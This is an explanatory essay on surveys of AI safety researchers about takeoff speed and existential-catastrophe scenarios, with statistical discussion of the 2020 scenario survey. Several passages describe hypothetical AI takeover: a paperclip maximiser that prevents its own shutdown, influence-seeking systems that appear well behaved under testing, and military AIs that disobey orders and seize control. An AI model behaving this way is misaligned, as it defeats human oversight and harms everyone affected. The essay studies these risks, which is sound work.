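# What surveys of AI safety researchers in 2020 and 2021 showed about takeoff and catastrophe scenarios

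## What were safety researchers disagreeing about in 2020?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) uses the name "AI existential safety" for the effort to stop AI from posing risks as grave as human extinction. In 2020 and 2021, a handful of small surveys asked people working on that problem how an AI disaster would most likely happen and how probable they thought it was. The largest was the scenario survey of August 2020, reported in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021). Much of the interest in the results comes from a dispute about how quickly AI would overtake humanity. The field began with the idea that one machine would do so almost overnight, and by 2020 some people believed that most researchers had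 abandoned that idea.

The disaster in question is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Definitions differ in detail. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which covers extinction and any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, and contrasts it with Nick Bostrom's broader one, which covers all intelligent life originating on Earth. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, identifies further choices in defining the term, such as whether to judge the loss by how events turn out or by what one could expect beforehand. The inclusion of lost potential matters most for reading the surveys, because it means that a future in which everybody survives, and even lives well, can still count as an existential catastrophe if people have permanently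 lost their say over what happens next.

### Two pictures of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff involves a sudden jump in capability and lasts days to months. In a gradual takeoff, there is no such jump, and weaker systems change the world before the strongest ones exist. Writers also call gradual takeoff "slow", "soft" or "continuous", but they don't always mean the same thing by these terms.

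The idea behind fast takeoff is older than the field, and Burden and colleagues trace it to I. J. Good. He reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could in turn build a better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, later worked out why such a machine might be dangerous and collected the arguments in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

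Bostrom's best-known illustration is a system whose only task is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would serve that goal to turn the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, to acquire more resources, and to prevent anyone from switching the system off, since it makes no paperclips while off. None of this requires malice. Bostrom argues that self-protection and resource-gathering help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with a badly chosen goal would probably end up in conflict with people. Speed makes the conflict much worse, because if a system pulls ahead within days, its makers have no time to notice the mistake and other developers have no time to catch up.

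The scenario survey condensed this into its "Superintelligence" scenario, in which one AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future then contains very little that people value. Carlier and colleagues later conceded that the name was probably a mistake because Bostrom's book describes many scenarios, though they thought this was the one most readers remembered.

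Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued for the rival view in a February 2018 essay. He reasoned that a worse version of a machine usually arrives before a better one because it is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of a generally capable AI would affect the world almost as much as the better one. If both premises hold, weaker AI will already have transformed the world when the most powerful systems appear. Christiano thought the history of technology mostly supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

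Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. The two species are closely related, but only humans have developed advanced technology. If AI passes through a chimpanzee-like stage, it may be of little use and then quite suddenly become enormously useful. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for this kind of usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent advocate of the fast-takeoff view, rejected that answer in a written debate in 2021. He thought the human case showed that a small change in design can bring a large amount of general ability all at once, whatever the designer was aiming at. He also doubted that weaker AI would affect the economy much, because regulation and slow adoption would hold it back. So the two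 men disagreed largely about Christiano's second premise, that nearly as much capability brings nearly as much impact.

The disagreement has practical consequences. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that a sudden takeoff would come with little warning, and researchers would need a complete theory of how to make AI safe before they had any chance to learn by trial and error. A gradual takeoff would allow for mistakes and corrections, but it would also leave the outcome to ordinary political and economic competition, in which no single actor has much control.

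### Christiano's output-doubling test

"Fast" and "slow" are hard to argue about, so Christiano proposed a test. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a one-year interval. He added that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year doubling. A later question to forum users used the four-year version.

The table applies the test to an invented world, with output set at 100 to begin with.

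| Year | Output at year's end | Growth during the year | Growth over the last four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 105 | 5% | |
| 2 | 112 | 7% | |
| 3 | 125 | 12% | |
| 4 | 145 | 16% | 45% |
| 5 | 180 | 24% | 71% |
| 6 | 235 | 31% | 110% |
| 7 | 330 | 40% | 164% |
| 8 | 700 | 112% | 383% |

Output more than doubles between the end of year 2 and the end of year 6, from 112 to 235, but does not double within a single year until year 8. Because the four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling starts, this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, or a gradual one in the terms used here. If output had instead grown by 3% a year through year 7 and then doubled in year 8, it would have grown by only about 13% in any four-year period before the jump, and the takeoff would count as fast.

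Even the gradual path is extremely fast by historical standards. Doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. According to a comment under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the fastest doubling of US output on record took roughly 15 years, which is less than 5% a year. In the invented world, output rises sevenfold in eight years.

The word "slow" has therefore caused much confusion. Bostrom's own scale, as Daniel Kokotajlo summarises it for the research organisation AI Impacts, runs from slow takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, through moderate ones of months or years, to fast ones of minutes to days. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition can easily be moderate by Bostrom's. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* points out that in the standard graphs of the two views, the "slow" line is above the "fast" line at every point, because AI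 starts to matter earlier when progress is gradual. It also describes a different measure of takeoff speed, the time AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of jobs to being able to automate all of them. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, on the grounds that people hear "slow" and assume that powerful AI is a long way off.

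Kokotajlo also checked how often past economic growth would have failed the test. Using estimates of gross world product, he looked for any doubling that did not follow an earlier doubling taking at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in as little as 4,000 years before that, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Nothing in the last five thousand years counts as an exception, which gives Christiano some support, though it is fairly weak. The early records are sparse, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, and a believer in fast takeoff could reply that the arrival of agriculture is a better comparison for advanced AI than anything more recent.

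World output may also be the wrong thing to measure. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant argues from economic history that the point of no return can pass before growth visibly accelerates. Yudkowsky expects a more extreme case, in which growth continues at an ordinary rate until AI kills everyone. The test would classify that future as fast only if what the machines did afterwards counted as output.

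### Christiano's failure scenarios

Christiano's 2018 essay was about the pace of change and left open what would go wrong. He took up that question in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), where he says that failure will probably not look like the stereotype of a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He offers a two-part account instead.

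Part 1 is about goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning tries a great many strategies and keeps those that score well, so it is much better at pursuing these goals than others. In one of Christiano's examples, an automated police force is given the goal of reducing reported crime, which is easier to measure than actual crime. It might suppress complaints and hide its failures, and citizens would feel safer without being safer. If the same thing happens across companies, investment and legislation, human intentions gradually stop steering society. People can patch the measures for a while, but eventually that work also becomes so complicated that they have to hand it to machines with easily measured goals. Many people will be getting richer in the meantime, and there may never be a day on which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

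In part 2, training accidentally produces systems that seek influence. Developers select AI systems for good performance, and a system that seeks influence would perform well in order to gain more. Tests for good behaviour may then reward the systems that are best at appearing well behaved. Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. One of his examples is an automated corporation that one day takes the money and runs. Society could survive isolated failures of this kind, but the catastrophe comes once it depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might set off a cascade in which influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they no longer gain anything from it.

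A gradual takeoff can end in a sudden catastrophe. Part 2 requires a long period in which AI spreads through the economy, but its last stage is rapid and violent. Christiano's forecast also depended on speed. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected something closer to the stereotype, with the same basic problems arising inside one AI laboratory. Some readers took his scenarios to be milder than they are. One commenter complained that the wording led people to imagine a future without robot armies seizing control, and argued that the kind of systems Christiano describes would end up commanding whatever military force mattered. Another thought the stereotype was still quite plausible if plenty of spare computing power was available when the last missing idea was found.

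### The 2019 exchange and the case for a survey

When Christiano's 2018 essay came out, *Will AI see sudden progress?*, a companion piece from AI Impacts on the same question, described the debate so far as disappointing because hardly anyone had changed anyone else's mind. But in 2020, a participant in a question session with the researcher Ben Garfinkel, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, wrote that many people in the community had become more sceptical of the classic arguments over the previous two or three years, and that Christiano's essay seemed to have been "pretty influential in shifting views". Another forum contributor recalled hearing as early as the summer of 2017 that the Bostrom and Yudkowsky model was out of date. These are individual recollections, and they depend heavily on whom the writers knew.

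The disagreement became public in November 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money. A pseudonymous user had criticised 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, for giving too much weight to AI safety. The user argued, among other things, that most researchers seemed to be moving from the fast-takeoff view to a softer one, in which the effects of AI are spread widely, and that much existing safety work was harder to justify if the softer view was right.

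Another user doubted the premise, replying that researchers' estimates of takeoff speed appeared to vary a great deal and that pointing to particular essays could not show how opinion was distributed. The user added that the published essays might mislead, because researchers who expected a sudden takeoff soon could be less willing to say so in public. Asked why, the user listed many possible reasons, including that these researchers might fear looking like extremists or like alarmists in search of funding, discouraging talented people from joining the field, or encouraging governments and companies to race. One participant in the thread was unconvinced, and suggested that people tend to exaggerate risks and that frightening opinions carried some prestige in this community.

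Nobody in the exchange had data. The user who proposed the silence theory called the reasons behind it "mere intuitions and wild speculations", and the theory may well be wrong. The objection about essays does not depend on it. Far more people read essays than write them, so a change of mind among the writers is weak evidence of what the rest think. The thread contained a good example of the risk of generalizing from a few people. The critic of 80,000 Hours had cited interviews in which researchers said that AI would probably be safe by default, and one of those researchers pointed out that AI Impacts had sought out people with that opinion.

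Carlier and colleagues gave similar reasons for running the scenario survey. The original scenarios had drawn criticism, alternatives had appeared mostly as blog posts, and it was no longer clear which ones experts found most plausible. The team wanted to learn which scenarios deserved detailed study and to show the full range of opinion, since the views of leading researchers influence everyone else in the field.

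They asked for conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of a particular scenario given that AI has caused an existential catastrophe. This is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by that route divided by the probability that AI causes a catastrophe at all. A researcher who puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and the chance of a catastrophe through part 2 of "What failure looks like" at 0.5% would give part 2 a conditional probability of 25%. So would a far more worried colleague whose figures are 50% and 12.5%.

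## Which failure scenarios did researchers find most likely?

On average, the 75 researchers who answered the scenario survey gave roughly equal probabilities to its five described scenarios and a somewhat higher probability to "other scenarios". Individual answers varied widely, and most respondents had little confidence in their own estimates. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett considered this disagreement and low confidence to be their main finding.

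### The questionnaire

The team invited 135 researchers, some independent and the others at leading AI safety and AI governance organisations, and 56% replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* lists twelve of the organisations. Five are academic: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, and Mila in Montreal. The others are AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Partnership on AI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), a catalogue of polls on the dangers of AI, includes only two surveys of safety and governance researchers, and this is the larger.

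Nobody on the three-person team had experience with surveys. They tested the questions in about ten calls, in which a volunteer filled in the questionnaire while thinking aloud, and revised the wording until the volunteers were mostly satisfied. Respondents chose each probability from a list of options, because the team had learned that people reason badly about very small probabilities when they supply their own numbers. The team promised that only its members would see individual answers. They did not preregister the study, that is, commit in advance to hypotheses or a method of analysis. This hardly affects a reported median, but it leaves the team freer to choose which patterns to emphasize.

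The questionnaire defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Respondents estimated the probability of each of five scenarios, given that such a catastrophe had occurred. The team had picked the five that featured most in earlier discussion.

Three of the scenarios involve AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. One is "Superintelligence", and the other two come from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which describes part 1 as "going out with a whimper" and part 2 as "going out with a bang". In the questionnaire's wording, part 1 ends with humans permanently losing "some influence", and part 2 ends with humans extinct or without any influence over the future. Part 1 counted only if neither "Superintelligence" nor part 2 also happened.

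In the remaining two scenarios, the direct cause is something people do deliberately. The war scenario, for which the team cited work by Allan Dafoe, is a war between humans that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI. The combatants might use nuclear weapons or weapons that depend on AI. The misuse scenario, for which the team cited Holden Karnofsky, covers any other case in which someone causes an existential catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI. The blogger Scott Alexander gave examples of both in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, written in the summer of 2021. One country might gain a military advantage from AI and use it before its rivals catch up, or the rivals might see this coming and strike first. For misuse, he suggested terrorists with AI-designed bioweapons, or a dictatorship that becomes so good at predicting and crushing dissent that it never falls.

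The team asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This keeps out guesses by people who had barely heard of a scenario, but it may also push all the estimates up a little, because someone who has spent hours on a scenario probably found it plausible enough to be worth the time. The rule also means that the figures for different scenarios may come from different groups of people.

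### Medians and means

In June 2021, the team published an abridged version of the results and offered a fuller one on request. The abridged version gives only ranges for the medians and means of the five scenarios. More precise means come from a preprint of the full paper, which was not public at the time but was quoted in other writing. The table combines both sources.

| Scenario | Median | Mean, abridged write-up | Mean, preprint |
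|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | 10–12.5% | 15–18% | 16% |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | 10–12.5% | 15–18% | 16% |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | 10–12.5% | 15–18% | 18% |
| War | 10–12.5% | 15–18% | 26% together with misuse |
| Misuse | 10–12.5% | 15–18% | 26% together with war |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 25% | 25% |

The medians add up to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%, which can happen even when each respondent's answers add up to 100%. For example, six respondents might each have a different favourite among the six options, and give 50% to that favourite and 10% to each of the other five. Each option then gets five answers of 10% and one of 50%, so its median is 10% and its mean is 16.7%. The six medians add up to only 60%, while the six means add up to 100%. The size of the highest answers affects the mean but not the median. In the survey too, the means are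 well above the medians, because a minority of respondents gave a scenario a much higher probability than was typical.

To gauge concern about AI systems with the wrong goals, the team added up each respondent's answers for "Superintelligence" and the two parts of "What failure looks like". The median of these totals was 50%, so at least half of the respondents thought that, if AI does cause an existential catastrophe, there is at least a 50% chance that one of these three scenarios will be the cause. Adding the three scenarios' medians would give only 30% to 37.5%, because medians of separate answers do not generally add up to the median of the totals. The team took the 50% figure to mean that worry about misaligned AI was still widespread in the field but was far from the only concern.

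The preprint's means for the same three scenarios are 16%, 16% and 18%, which add up to 50%, but the figure quoted for the three together is 49%. According to the note that accompanies these figures, the difference arises because adding the answers first and then taking the mean is not the same as adding the three means. That explanation cannot be right if everyone answered every question, because both methods then add up the same answers and divide by the same number of respondents.

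The missing point must therefore come from rounding or from skipped questions. Rounding alone could explain it, since means of 15.6%, 15.7% and 17.7% add up to 49% but round to 16%, 16% and 18%, which add up to 50%. Skipped questions could also lower the total, because each one counts as zero in a respondent's total but is left out of the mean for that scenario. Suppose one respondent answers 20%, 10% and 20%, and another answers 10% and 20% for the first and third scenarios but skips the second. The scenario means are 15%, 10% and 20%, which add up to 45%, but the respondents' totals are 50% and 30%, with a mean of 40%.

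The figures for war and misuse suggest that skipped questions did play a part. If both means are at least 15%, as in the abridged write-up, they should total about 30%, but the preprint gives 26%, a gap too large for rounding to explain. The 26% may have come from subtraction, since it is exactly what remains of 100% after taking away 49% and 25%. The means for all six options, using the abridged write-up where the preprint has no separate figure, add up to at least 105%, or about 102% after every allowance for rounding. The total can exceed 100% if some people left questions blank, or if some gave probabilities that did not add up to 100%, which would be easy to do when picking each one from a list. The median of 12.5% is a weaker clue to skipping. With 75 answers, the median is the middle answer, and 12.5% would be an odd option to put on a list. It could be halfway between 10% and 15%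 if the number of answers were even.

Respondents gave the described scenarios similar probabilities on average. The largest difference between any two means is about three percentage points, and with 75 respondents and a wide spread of answers, chance could easily produce it. The near-equality also depends on how the survey divided up the possibilities. If it had treated both parts of "What failure looks like" as one scenario, that scenario would have had a mean of about 34%, twice that of "Superintelligence". If it had split "Superintelligence" into several versions, each would have looked less likely than the other scenarios. The results do show that no single described scenario dominated respondents' expectations. "Superintelligence" was not the clear favourite, but respondents had not dismissed it either, although 69% said that they had lowered their estimate of it since entering the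 field.

### How much the respondents disagreed

Equal averages can arise when everyone considers the scenarios equally likely or when each person is certain of a different one, so the survey paper gives two measures of spread. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%, so the range was 15 points. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between an answer and the mean, and for "Superintelligence" it was 13 points. Across the six options, the interquartile ranges were between 15 and 31 points and the mean absolute deviations between 9 and 18 points. Every option received 70% or more from at least one respondent.

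A deviation of 13 points is hard to interpret without something to compare it with, so the authors calculated what the figure would be if respondents were as divided as possible. They imagined six camps of equal size, each putting 100% on a different option and 0% on the other five. The mean for each option is then 1/6. One sixth of the respondents answered 100% and are 5/6 away from the mean, while five sixths answered 0% and are 1/6 away. The mean absolute deviation is therefore

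(1/6 × 5/6) + (5/6 × 1/6) = 2 × 1/6 × 5/6 = 10/36, or about 28 points.

The next table compares this case with two milder ones, including the six people with different favourites described above. In each of the three groups, all six options have the same median.

| Invented group | Median for each option | Mean for each option | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives each option an equal share | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0 points |
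| Each person gives 50% to a different favourite and 10% to each of the rest | 10% | 16.7% | 11.1 points |
| Each person gives 100% to a different favourite | 0% | 16.7% | 27.8 points |

Medians can be equal whether respondents agree completely or disagree sharply. The survey's deviations of 9 to 18 points are about one third to two thirds of the benchmark. Most respondents thought some scenarios were more likely than others but did not fully commit to them.

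The benchmark works less well for "other scenarios" because the largest possible deviation depends on the mean. For a mean of m, the largest deviation is 2 × m × (1 − m), which happens when every answer is either 0% or 100%. That is about 27 points for "Superintelligence", which had a mean of 16%, and 37.5 points for "other scenarios", which had a mean of 25%. The "Superintelligence" answers were about half as spread out as possible.

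Respondents were also quite willing to dismiss scenarios. The authors counted how many gave a low probability to one or more of them:

- 96% gave at least one scenario 10% or less, 89% gave at least two scenarios 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three scenarios 10% or less.
- 77% gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and 51% gave at least two scenarios 5% or less.

These counts show that at most 4% of respondents, or about three people, can have spread their probability evenly over the list. Anyone who did so would have given every option about 17%, with no answer of 10% or less. The averages were therefore not level simply because people without a real opinion split their probability equally.

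The counts are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem, because the percentages could have been just as high if everyone had dismissed the same two or three scenarios. The medians and interquartile ranges are better evidence that respondents disagreed about every scenario. For each of the five, the median was 12.5% or less, so at least half of the answers were no higher than that. The interquartile range was at least 15 points, and since no answer can be below zero, at least a quarter of the answers must have been 15% or more.

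The respondents had little confidence in their estimates. They rated their certainty on a scale from 0, for answers chosen at random, to 6, for estimates as solid as the odds on a fair die, and the median rating was 2. This makes their disagreement look a little less serious, because two people who answer 5% and 25% with little confidence may hold similar views. The low confidence is also a reason not to read much into any particular number. One of the authors, replying to criticism in a comment under *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, recommended taking the results with a grain of salt and called them "signposts" to the scenarios that people found most plausible.

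If the field had split into schools of thought, researchers' answers for different scenarios would probably be correlated. People who worried about hostile AI, for instance, might give high figures to "Superintelligence" and part 2 of "What failure looks like", and low ones to war and misuse. Rob Bensinger, who had run his own survey of researchers a month before the results came out, asked whether there were strong correlations. Clarke replied in the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* that there seemed to be only weak correlations between some of the scenarios, but that they might have been stronger without the one-hour rule.

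When a respondent's six answers must add up to 100%, raising one means lowering others, so some correlation is unavoidable. If the answers for all six options vary by the same amount, the average correlation between two of them is −0.2, even when respondents' opinions follow no pattern. Weak correlations are therefore roughly what one would expect from people who disagree individually. They are not evidence of two or three camps, but with so few respondents, some of whom skipped questions, the survey could easily have missed a modest pattern.

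### The "other scenarios"

"Other scenarios", the one option without a description, had the highest median, at 20%. Because it covered any number of possibilities, a respondent could give it 20% without believing that any single unlisted scenario was as likely as war. Still, a typical respondent thought there was about a one in five chance that the actual cause would be none of the most widely discussed scenarios.

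Some respondents described what they meant by "other" scenarios. The survey team left these descriptions out of the abridged version, but reported that most of the scenarios had never had a public write-up and that the rest had received less study than the five on the list. Several people who read the fuller results told the team that the written answers were the most interesting part. At least a few respondents described variations on "Superintelligence" or on one of the parts of "What failure looks like". Counting those answers as misaligned AI would raise its share of the probability above the 49% average for the three listed scenarios. Even if every "other" answer belonged there, which is very unlikely, the share would be only about 74%.

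Respondents considered "Superintelligence" no more likely than the other scenarios, although it had received far more scrutiny and nearly all the others had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. The authors therefore recommended working out the neglected scenarios in more detail and looking for new ones. They acknowledged that researchers had already made some attempts to discuss these questions and still disagreed, which could mean that more discussion would not settle much. However, they thought so little work had been done that easy progress was still possible. That is plausible, but the survey cannot confirm it, since opinions could vary this widely either because the questions are neglected or because they are very hard.

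### Alexander's reading, and a dispute about priorities

Alexander, who had access to the unpublished paper when he wrote about the survey, said the winner among the scenarios was "nobody in particular". He found it interesting that concern had spread well beyond the superintelligence scenario over the previous few years, that people in the field had no unified picture of what would go wrong, and that even they mostly gave a low probability to AI causing a catastrophe.

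The equality surprised him, because he had expected war and misuse to score higher than more speculative ideas such as "Superintelligence". He reasoned that even if the speculation is entirely correct, people could destroy themselves with weaker AI first. He has a point, but he doesn't account for how much damage the earlier disaster would have to do. A war that killed most of humanity would be appalling, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Someone who considers an AI-related war quite likely could still give it a low figure in this survey, because wars rarely kill everyone. An AI takeover is more likely to be permanent, since the AI would have no reason to give up control.

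*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* also contains the only public breakdown by field of work. People in government and policy were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, and people on the technical side were somewhat more worried about failures to give AI the right goals. Alexander estimated the difference at around 10% versus 15%, from graphs he found hard to read. He noted that this is small in absolute terms but fairly large in relative terms. The difference may also be due to chance. If the graphs show averages, the two groups were about the same size, and answers varied as much as they did for "Superintelligence", a five-point gap would occur by chance about one time in ten or more often. If the difference is real, we can't tell from the survey whether people choose to work on the danger they already find most likely or come to find a danger more likely because they think about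 it all day.

In 2023, a forum user named Maxime Riche tried to use the results to set priorities. He matched each scenario with a type of work that would make it less likely, and his rough calculation suggested that improving cooperation was only about half as important as solving the hard version of the alignment problem. Work on partial solutions to alignment came out as equally important. He found this confusing and asked whether it made sense. Clarke doubted that anyone should draw such conclusions, because the respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one type of work could reduce several risks. Better cooperation, for example, would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He thought comparing specific plans would be much more useful than comparing whole fields.

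Riche was not fully persuaded. He answered that uncertainty is a reason to spread effort over several kinds of work, and that it justifies ignoring the survey only if better information exists elsewhere. He was right that a low-confidence estimate can still be the best one available. But Clarke's point about overlapping benefits is harder to answer, because it affects the calculation even if every probability in the survey is accurate. The figures describe how a catastrophe might happen, and the team deliberately did not ask what would prevent one.

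## Did all respondents answer the same question?

Clarke had told Riche that the scenarios overlapped. Riche also replied, in the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, that the overlaps did not look very big to him, especially between the three scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals and the two about war and misuse. The size of the overlaps affects both his attempt to set priorities and how to read the survey's results. If one imagined catastrophe fits several options, two respondents who agree about the future can still give different numbers, so some of the disagreement that the team reported may have been about what the questions meant.

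### Overlapping scenarios

The team wrote two rules to keep the scenarios from overlapping. Part 1 of "What failure looks like" did not count if "Superintelligence" or part 2 also happened, and misuse did not count if it took place in a war that would not have occurred without developments in AI. The five scenarios form ten pairs, and the rules separate only three of those pairs. The misuse rule also has a gap. Suppose two countries go to war over an old border dispute, and one of them releases a pathogen that AI helped it design, which kills everyone. This counts as war because humanity would have survived without developments in AI, and it also counts as misuse because the war would have broken out anyway.

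Longer stories can fit even more options. In one possible story, two rival powers race to automate their armies and weapons factories, each afraid of falling behind. A crisis becomes a war that neither side would have started without its new weapons. The war kills hundreds of millions of people, but humanity could still recover. But during the fighting, the AI systems on both sides stop obeying orders, because training had accidentally taught them to seek influence. Within days, one of them overpowers the rest and takes permanent control of the world.

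A respondent could classify this story as war, since the catastrophe grew out of a war that AI had made worse. It also resembles part 2 of "What failure looks like", in which many influence-seeking systems fail together, and Christiano named war as a possible trigger for that failure. It resembles "Superintelligence" too, because it ends with a single hostile AI in charge.

Ana and Ben are two invented respondents who agree about everything except how to classify this story. Both give it a 20% probability, given that AI has caused an existential catastrophe. Ana counts it under war because the war led to the catastrophe, while Ben counts it under part 2 because the AI systems carried it out.

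| Option | What both believe | Ana's answer | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| War | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Misuse | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Other scenarios | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The story above | 20% | | |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Their answers differ by 20 points on two of the options, although they expect the same things to happen. Ana's total for the three scenarios about misaligned AI is 30%, and Ben's is 50%. The survey's wording supports Ben's answer better, because deliberate human action was the direct cause in its war scenario, but Ana could reply that going to war was a deliberate action. A third respondent might count the story under every option it fits, so that her answers add up to 140%. Answers like hers may be another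 reason the survey's mean probabilities add up to more than 100%.

If people agree on how likely each story is but sort the ambiguous ones into different options, their answers for any one option can differ by at most the combined probability of the ambiguous stories. In the real survey, a quarter of the answers for "Superintelligence" were 5% or lower, and a quarter were 20% or higher. Sorting could explain that gap on its own only if the ambiguous stories had a combined probability of at least 15%.

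Riche's view implies they make up less than that, but he said he was unsure, and nobody has measured it. The boundaries may also be blurred. Samuel Martin later used the scenario survey as the starting point for *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a study of how people might misuse very powerful AI. He points out that a war fought with AI could cause an existential catastrophe directly, or could make a later one more likely by spreading dangerous technology and leaving the survivors hostile to one another. He also sees no precise line between misuse and misalignment, since people who misuse AI may hand decisions over to it, and autonomous weapons may then behave in ways nobody intended.

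Clarke tried to make some of these distinctions himself in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (2022). He separated wars that cause extinction or permanent collapse from wars that only leave humanity less able to deal with other dangers. Under this scheme, Ana and Ben would probably both have classed their story as an AI takeover, with the war as a contributing factor. In the discussion below the post, Clarke conceded that the boundary between a technology that causes a catastrophe and one that merely raises the risk was fuzzy. A commenter had trouble placing a permanent dictatorship, which seemed to belong in two branches.

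Before the survey went out, some of the volunteers who tested the questionnaire disagreed about whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive. The team would make a change for one tester, and the next would suggest undoing it. Clarke concluded that testers are good at finding flaws but much worse at fixing them. Several respondents later pointed out that the final scenarios were not mutually exclusive, and Clarke agreed.

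Some respondents used the "other scenarios" option for variations on the listed scenarios, so respondents did sort similar ideas differently. Martin, who had transcripts of all the written answers, mentions AI systems that pursue the goals people gave them and seem aligned but cause harm that nobody foresaw, which is close to part 1 of "What failure looks like". Other answers described AI making the world too stable and locking it into a very bad state. Alexander's examples of misuse in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* included a permanent dictatorship, so a respondent who understood the options as he did would have put at least some of these futures under misuse.

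### Catastrophes "due to AI"

All the conditional probabilities also depend on which catastrophes a respondent counted. The questionnaire's definition included any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. The team gave three kinds of example: AI causes the catastrophe directly, AI is a risk factor without which the catastrophe would not have happened, or humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

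A reader of the published results noticed that this covers catastrophes AI could have prevented. Suppose nobody has developed AI with general human-level ability by 2050, and a nuclear war that year causes an existential catastrophe. If an aligned AI would have prevented the war, then developing AI differently would have avoided the catastrophe, so it technically counts as due to AI. An asteroid impact that a sufficiently capable AI could have stopped might count for the same reason.

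In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one respondent recalled being unsure whether to include such cases. One of the survey's authors told the reader that the team had meant to include them but should have said so in the instructions. In another reply, the team called the reader's criticism justified. They guessed that most participants had not thought of these cases and that the effect on the results was probably small, but they took the respondent's comment as a sign that the issue was "not irrelevant".

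Another commenter objected that the definition combined the danger of using too much AI with the danger of using too little, which call for opposite responses, such as stopping AI research or giving it more money. An author replied that combining them was reasonable, since humanity could avoid both by making different decisions about AI, and that the survey was never meant to cover remedies. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it would only help if respondents had all applied it the same way.

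A calculation shows what happens if respondents answered different questions. Suppose a respondent sees an 8% chance of an existential catastrophe that AI helps to cause, including 2% for "Superintelligence" and 2% for scenarios not on the list. The respondent also sees a 4% chance of a catastrophe that AI had no part in but could have prevented.

- If the respondent leaves out the preventable catastrophes, "Superintelligence" gets 2/8, or 25%, and "other scenarios" also gets 2/8, or 25%.
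- If the respondent includes them, "Superintelligence" gets 2/12, or about 17%, and "other scenarios" gets (2 + 4)/12, or 50%.

In the second case, the preventable catastrophes go under "other scenarios" because the survey's war option covered only wars that developments in AI had made worse. The broader reading reduces the estimates for all five described scenarios by a third, so their ratios stay the same. It therefore could not have made the five averages nearly equal, but it could have helped to make "other scenarios" the highest.

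The authors' guess that this happened rarely is plausible. Martin's list of ideas from the "other" answers includes failures of automated infrastructure, the gradual erosion of values and institutions, and AI running bureaucracies without human oversight, but nothing like a disaster that AI should have prevented. This supports the guess but doesn't prove it, because the list summarizes themes and a respondent could have counted such disasters without writing about them.

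### The names and descriptions of the scenarios

The label "Superintelligence", which the team came to regret, referred to a book, but the questionnaire described a narrower scenario in which one AI system with hostile goals quickly rose to dominance. A respondent who relied on the title and memories of the book might also have included a small group of AI systems, or one that took years to gain control. Someone who read the description strictly might have excluded even Bostrom's paperclip maker, which is not hostile to humanity.

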